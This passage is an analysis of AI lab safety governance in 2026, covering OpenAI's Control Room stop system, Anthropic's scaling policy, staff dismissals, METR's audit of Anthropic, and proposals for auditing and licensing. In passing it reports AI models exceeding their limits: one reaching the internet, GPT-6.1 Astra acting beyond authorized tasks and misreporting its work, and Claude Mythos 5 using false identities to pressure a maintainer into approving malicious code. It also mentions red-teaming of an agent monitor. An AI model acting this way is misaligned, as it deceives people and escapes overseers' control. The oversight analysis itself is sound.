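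The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it. Britain's nuclear regulator reads an operator's safety case and can refuse permission to run the plant. If OpenAI writes the safety case and its own executives accept it, the document may make the executives think harder and will leave a record of what they knew, but it gives safety researchers no new power to stop them.

Another change gives the company's monitoring staff something close to a stop button. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), describes a central system called the Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, so individual research teams don't have to build their own. If monitors detect that a model has broken through its restrictions and reached the internet, they alert the security team and pause the work automatically. The change followed an incident in September,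 when a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models for 11 days.

With an automatic pause, nobody has to persuade a product manager to stop work. But the pause covers only one kind of emergency, and senior staff decide when work resumes. The Control Room would not help a researcher who thinks a well-behaved model contains too much information about viruses.

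### Anthropic's scaling policy and its trust

Anthropic first published its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It borrowed the idea of rising safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It also promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause until the safeguards caught up. This went beyond the usual statements of principle, and Anthropic made the promise without waiting for competitors to do the same.

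A responsible scaling officer oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Under the rules at the time, he and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Kaplan's position was almost the opposite of a hospital ethics consultant's. He had real authority over a release and would have been hard to dismiss, but he was also a senior executive with a founder's stake in the company.

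The trust is supposed to provide independence. Its trustees are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect some of the company's directors, with the right to elect a majority over time. The trustees can't stop a launch themselves and would have to work through the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Trustees choose their own successors, so management can't appoint its allies. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust is most vulnerable when investors are unhappy.

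In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if one careful company stops while the others continue, less careful developers will set the pace. That may well be right about what a lone pause would achieve. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise barely constrained it then because its models were nowhere near the danger levels. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research didn't constrain scientists at first either, but only Parliament can change that limit, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own promise.

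OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are better than nothing, but if every lab adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lower safeguards across the industry, leaving the other companies slightly more careful than the worst one.

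### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The concerns were whether it stayed within the tasks users had authorized and accurately reported to them what it had done.

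This is the best example so far of safety tests stopping a product. OpenAI had planned to release this major model the following month and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The model failed tests run by safety staff, and OpenAI didn't release it to customers.

Scientists outside the company welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford thought such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

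Barez is right to worry. OpenAI's executives may have had their own reasons to act on the staff's findings that month. After a summer of incidents, a model that exceeded its instructions could have embarrassed the company in front of regulators and future investors. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will act on bad test results in those circumstances. It doesn't show what they would do if they disagreed with the testers, or if the danger were less likely to embarrass them. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the product line was delayed only briefly. That is how a good safety process should work, provided OpenAI had fixed the problem and not merely taught the model to pass the test.

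### Two teams that closed

OpenAI's safety staff have been less secure than its safety procedures. In May 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which had never received the computing power it was promised. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, went to Anthropic to do similar work. In May 2026 OpenAI listed its head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its new framework. The head of safety systems announced his departure in July, and in August the company ended its Preparedness team, which it had set up in 2023 to study catastrophic risks from its models.

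Closing a team doesn't prove that a company is doing less safety work. OpenAI moved resources toward safety in the same month it closed the Preparedness team, and the team's people and tests may have gone elsewhere in the company. Microsoft gave a similar defense when it eliminated its ethics and society team.

A separate safety team has a leader who can argue for its budget and a name that outsiders can ask about. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly suffered when it lost Ilya Sutskever. When a company spreads the same people across product teams, each of them has to argue for a budget alone, to a manager who has a launch deadline. Outsiders also find it harder to notice if the number of safety staff falls.

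### Three dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI gave no further details of what they had done.

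The researchers disputed OpenAI's account in a letter to its safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the summer's incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behavior open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

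Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. Frontier labs have secrets worth protecting, including details that would help someone steal a model, and a safety researcher can mishandle them like anyone else. OpenAI may also have been unable to say more without revealing the information it was protecting. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and from outside, a dismissal for careless handling of documents could look the same as one for being too frank with an investigator.

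The dismissals affect other employees the same way whoever was right. The researchers feared that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI talked about them, had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who briefs an outside evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of information, but not exactly where they crossed the line, so the safest course is to tell the evaluator less.

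OpenAI could have reduced this problem by letting someone independent review the evidence and publish a conclusion. Doctors and lawyers can at least expect a hearing before a professional body that their employer doesn't run. A society for AI safety practitioners could offer something similar, although it could not make OpenAI rehire anyone. ASBH did not offer to investigate cases in which hospitals punished their ethicists.

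The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company did so the following month.

### The case for leaving

Several people resigned before anyone could dismiss them. Jacob Coxon researched how to train models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026) reported his departure in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

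David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterward. He told Simon (2026) that the company's "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and went to work for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he objected less to Anthropic than to the race among frontier companies, which he wrote makes all of them spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. He would have considered it a success just to hold AI progress at its current speed, but he doubted that politicians would act while only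 the companies could see what their models were doing. He warned that a lab could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing", and he hoped that outside assessments would change that.

In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further and asked others to leave. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and he suspected that many of them were doing the same. He argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal. Each American lab claims that it must win because only it will behave well, but these claims can't both be true.

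Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His recruiting gives him an interest in the answer, but it also makes his advice more practical, because researchers who need an income would have somewhere else to work.

### The case for staying

Bengio conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best argument against him. Someone had to test GPT-6.1 Astra before any release, and nobody outside OpenAI could have done so without the company's permission. If OpenAI had released the model, a tester who had resigned in August would have learned about its faults in October, when users did. Kolter's committee also needs employees who will give it honest results, because its members are part-time and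 can't run the tests themselves.

Safety research often needs the newest models and many chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power by the company's standards, but a university team would usually have had much less. Methods for controlling very capable models are hard to develop without such a model to test them on. Engineers are also more likely to adopt a method from a colleague who can help them make it work.

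Employees can also criticize their company without leaving it. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan thought these statements set Coxon's departure apart from earlier ones. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled more easily than it can dismiss the current head of its alignment research.

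Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped between leaving their work to less conscientious people and taking part in something that may do enormous harm. If the most worried researchers all left, the next advisory group would be less worried and would probably recommend more launches.

This reasoning can justify almost anything. Coxon described its effect on his colleagues as an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which they kept their heads down and made their own part of the work as safe as they could. An employee can believe for ten years that she is about to become influential. To guard against this, she could decide in advance what would make her leave, such as an executive overruling her on a test she considers decisive, and tell a friend outside the company what she decided.

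Whether safety staff should stay or leave probably depends on the job. The case for staying is strongest for people whose findings directly inform release decisions, as the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did. It is weaker for people whose safety research mostly makes the product more pleasant to use. When people who train the models leave, as Coxon did, they at least deprive the company of something it needs. If all the safety staff resigned on the same day, the labs would be more dangerous and could still train their next models, because safety staff are such a small share of their employees.

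Safety staff have more leverage when the people who build the models back them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back within five days by threatening to leave together. Executives would find it much harder to overrule the researcher with the Thursday launch if a few hundred engineers said they would leave with her.

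## Outside evaluators and government bodies that check AI labs

Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR because he thought outsiders needed to see what was happening inside AI companies. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. In the fall of 2026 it published an unusually detailed study of Anthropic, which shows how much a frontier lab will reveal to outsiders and how much it will withhold.

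### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If models help to build their successors, they could become dangerous faster than anyone can prepare safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw training data that companies normally keep secret, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented".

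The access still had limits. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems. An evaluator who works mostly from a company's own records can more easily detect faulty reasoning than false figures.

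Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

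In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Researchers who can set up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for chips to run them.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow development. Readers can therefore check the benchmark calculation, but not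 the evidence that METR found more persuasive.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a plausible reason, and it concerns safety as well as commercial advantage. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and Anthropic alone decided which details were too sensitive. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

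Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also narrowed the study midway by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. Outsiders had no way to see that OpenAI had failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. This check would have let them see a similar shortfall at Anthropic.

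Anthropic could have refused the whole visit, because no law gave METR a right to enter. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had committed in September to stronger outside assessment. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such pledges make refusal embarrassing, but they still let the company choose the evaluator and the questions.

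### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic had publicly estimated that the speedup was significant but still less than twofold. The estimate mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for accelerated progress.

METR also read the private version of that report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. That is less than two, but METR reasonably thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

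METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, so it did not quite concede METR's point, but the criticism probably had some effect.

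In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the February edition of the same report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic nonetheless gave METR far more access a few months later. That is some evidence that a lab will tolerate an honest critic, although METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future by criticizing the redactions.

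### Who pays METR

METR is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It says it has never taken money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier labs, but it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months before August 2026. Its supporters include foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

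METR is therefore in a better position than a for-profit research review board, which needs its clients' fees, because it can publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing income. But it still needs the companies to give it access, and it would have little to publish if they all refused.

METR also hires from the same small group of people as the labs. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A ban on moves between labs and evaluators would be stricter, but it would also have kept out Benton, who knows from experience how Anthropic's safety team works.

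METR's publication terms have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic redact the review or veto its publication, though Anthropic did neither. In the November study, Anthropic could remove confidential facts, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

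### A proposal for AI auditors

METR negotiates its access with each company separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed replacing such private arrangements with something like the auditing of company accounts. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check a lab's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against common standards. They would examine the whole organization, including models that only employees use and how executives make safety decisions.

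The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is roughly the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second level, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. METR's work at Anthropic had some of its features, but on only one question. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level.

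Auditors would need accreditation, with different grades and endorsements for specialties. They would be overseen by a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

To prevent capture by industry, auditors would disclose their financial ties, and anyone moving between a lab and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. To limit political influence, private organizations would do the audits and the government would approve only the standards.

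The PCAOB's history makes that last protection look weak. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president appoints, removed the board's chair in 2021 and pushed out a later chair in 2025. Elizabeth Blackburn lost her seat on the president's bioethics council in much the same way.

Accreditation would add authority only if a law or a big customer required an accredited audit. Otherwise a lab could hire an unaccredited auditor, as a hospital can with ethics consultants. Accreditation also doesn't guarantee quality. American officials who oversee research review boards knew of no evidence that it had improved the boards' decisions. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR and other organizations that evaluate AI models, and these organizations might gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. But the same rules would restrict how they are paid and whom they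 hire, so self-interest explains at most part of the contributors' support for the proposal.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that talk of auditing is premature because there is so little to audit. There are no agreed rules for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, as there are for checking a company's profits, and most of the AI companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

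Cotra would rather have evaluators work as scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, testing them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the labs. In one example of such work, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

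Both approaches seem necessary. An auditor could already check whether a lab ran the tests it promised to run, or how it divided its computing power. But it would take research to find out whether those tests can detect a deceptive model, even if the auditor were accredited.

### When companies pay their accountants

The wish to protect their reputations does not always keep accountants honest. Arthur Andersen had an excellent reputation when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was hiding its debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

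Congress responded in 2002 with the law that created the PCAOB. The law also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, but the company being audited still paid for the audit.

Auditing probably improved, though it remained far from reliable. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures exaggerate the problem because inspectors pick many of the riskiest audits, and a deficiency means the auditor gathered too little evidence, which doesn't necessarily make the accounts wrong. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

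The best test of who should pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions, and the auditors reported remarkably low emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published the study in 2013, chose some factories at random for a different system. A central fund paid those factories' auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

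The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model. But the experiment is good evidence that auditors become more honest when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them. AI labs could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors and pay them from it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such alternatives.

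Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Alongside METR, Anthropic has chosen SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a large business helping clients adopt Anthropic's models, so although its evaluators may be careful, the firm benefits when customers trust Anthropic. Its position is closer to Andersen's at Enron than to METR's.

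### What the law requires

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosures. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act regulates models based on their capabilities and the computing power used to train them.

| Law | What the largest developers must provide | Which staff it protects | Can an official stop a release? |
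|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Employees responsible for assessing or managing severe risks | No |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Notice that a model is in the riskiest class, technical documents on request, and incident reports | Current and former workers, including contractors, who report breaches | Yes, the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
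| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours | No one specifically, though the state's general whistleblower law applies | No |

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign it give a safety framework and a detailed report on each risky model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must normally use outside evaluators too. They can release a model without waiting for the office to approve the report.

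California's law would protect a researcher who finds that her company's model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because it covers employees whose job is to assess such risks. If she reasonably believes that the model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, she can tell the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish her for doing so or enforce a contract that forbids it. A large company must also give her an anonymous way to report the danger internally. If her company fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

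SB 53 doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people whom employees responsible for safety may safely tell. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with the evaluator METR, and SB 53 would not have clearly protected such a conversation even if it concerned a catastrophic danger. An engineer who discovers the same danger but has no responsibility for safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers every employee but mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model is not always illegal.

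Even a perfectly protected report might not delay the launch. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a penalty only if the company has broken the law's rules on disclosure, honesty or following its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier lab. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its first version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it away before signing.

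The researcher could also write to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on the model, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and, if necessary, order it to keep the model off the European market. That order is the closest thing to a veto in the three laws, but it would apply only in Europe, and officials would have to investigate first and could hardly finish by Thursday. If the company fired the researcher from a job in San Francisco, she would probably have to rely on California law to get the job back.

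### Government institutes

Officials who receive such a report need someone who can tell whether it is right. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, with £100 million and no legal powers. Its technical staff grew to more than a hundred, making it the largest government team of its kind. The United States founded a counterpart inside its standards agency around the same time, with an initial budget of about $10 million. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

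Neither the British nor the American institute can match the labs' pay. The British institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service, and American federal salaries for similar jobs stop at around $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The institutes can still offer interesting work, public service and early access to every major company's models, and these attracted some very good people.

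Staff move between AI labs and the government institutes that evaluate them. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the nonprofit in which METR began, and later became head of AI safety at the American institute. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Nobody has shown that any of them favored a past or future employer. But an official who hopes to earn five times as much at a lab next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Requiring her to wait a year before taking such a job might deter her from joining the government at all.

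The institutes also depend on the companies' goodwill. Labs promised early access at Britain's AI summit in 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most had not let the British institute test models before release. By the end of 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies benefit from this testing because governments have information about weapons that private evaluators are not allowed to see. An institute's testers can bring in experts with security clearances to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous.

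Government tests have found serious problems. Bot Mutiny reports that in one test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of harm outside the test. Its staff could tell Anthropic, ministers and the public about this behavior, but had no power to keep the model off the market.

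### Whether to license AI companies

The American drug regulator shows what such power can do. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept asking for more. The manufacturer complained to her superiors, who backed her. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It injured about 10,000 babies around the world, but very few in the United States, where it had never gone on sale.

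Kelsey succeeded because the drug company needed her approval and didn't pay her salary. A good safety researcher at a drug company might have been just as well informed. In May 2023 Sam Altman himself suggested to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable AI models. Such an agency would require a company to show that its model was safe, whereas under SB 53 an official has to show that the company broke a rule.

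A license would also bind competitors. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because less careful companies would have carried on. If every company in the country needed the same approval, a careful lab would lose much less by waiting. Like British fertility clinics, companies also could not choose a more lenient regulator.

Opponents say a regulator would be too slow. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and a lab may have replaced its model by then. Delay can also cause harm, for example if the model under review would have found flaws in hospital software before criminals did. A regulator could work faster by approving a company's testing procedures in advance and reviewing only models that cross a danger threshold. But it would then see less of each model, and a company might be tempted to report its newest one as just below the threshold.

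Finding enough expertise is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone are skilled and agile enough. A regulator could hire METR or accredited auditors to run the tests and make the licensing decision itself. This would also give the auditors a client other than the lab. But Cotra's objection applies to licensing as well. If nobody knows how to show that a model will stay under human control, the regulator must either accept weak evidence or refuse every license. Some people who fear the worst from AI would welcome a refusal of every license, but they should then argue openly for a ban.

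Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI can afford a compliance department, while a start-up may not be able to, and critics suspected that Altman had this in mind. Altman told the senators that smaller companies and open-source projects should be exempt. A threshold like the one in SB 53 would exempt them, but it wouldn't help a new company that wanted to challenge the leaders with a large model. The established labs would also know the regulator's staff and probably hire some of them later.

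A government could abuse the power to stop a release, for instance by delaying a model whose answers annoyed the president. Fixed terms for regulators, published reasons for their decisions and a right of appeal to a court would make such abuse harder. A national license also could not prevent a foreign company from publishing a model that anyone can download, so its value would depend partly on agreements with other countries.

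It is also hard to decide when a company should need approval. METR's study included models that Anthropic's employees were using but the company never released to the public. A license required only for public release would not cover such models, even if one escaped or helped build a more dangerous successor. British embryo researchers need a license before they begin an experiment, and a comparable rule for AI would require approval before a large training run or before employees first use a model.

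The case for licensing is strongest where experts roughly agree on what counts as a bad result, as they do for a model that guides an amateur through making a biological weapon. A regulator could start by licensing only the few companies able to train such models. The companies would object to the delay, as thalidomide's manufacturer did, but FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey could make that manufacturer wait more than a year because it could not sell the drug in the United States without her approval.
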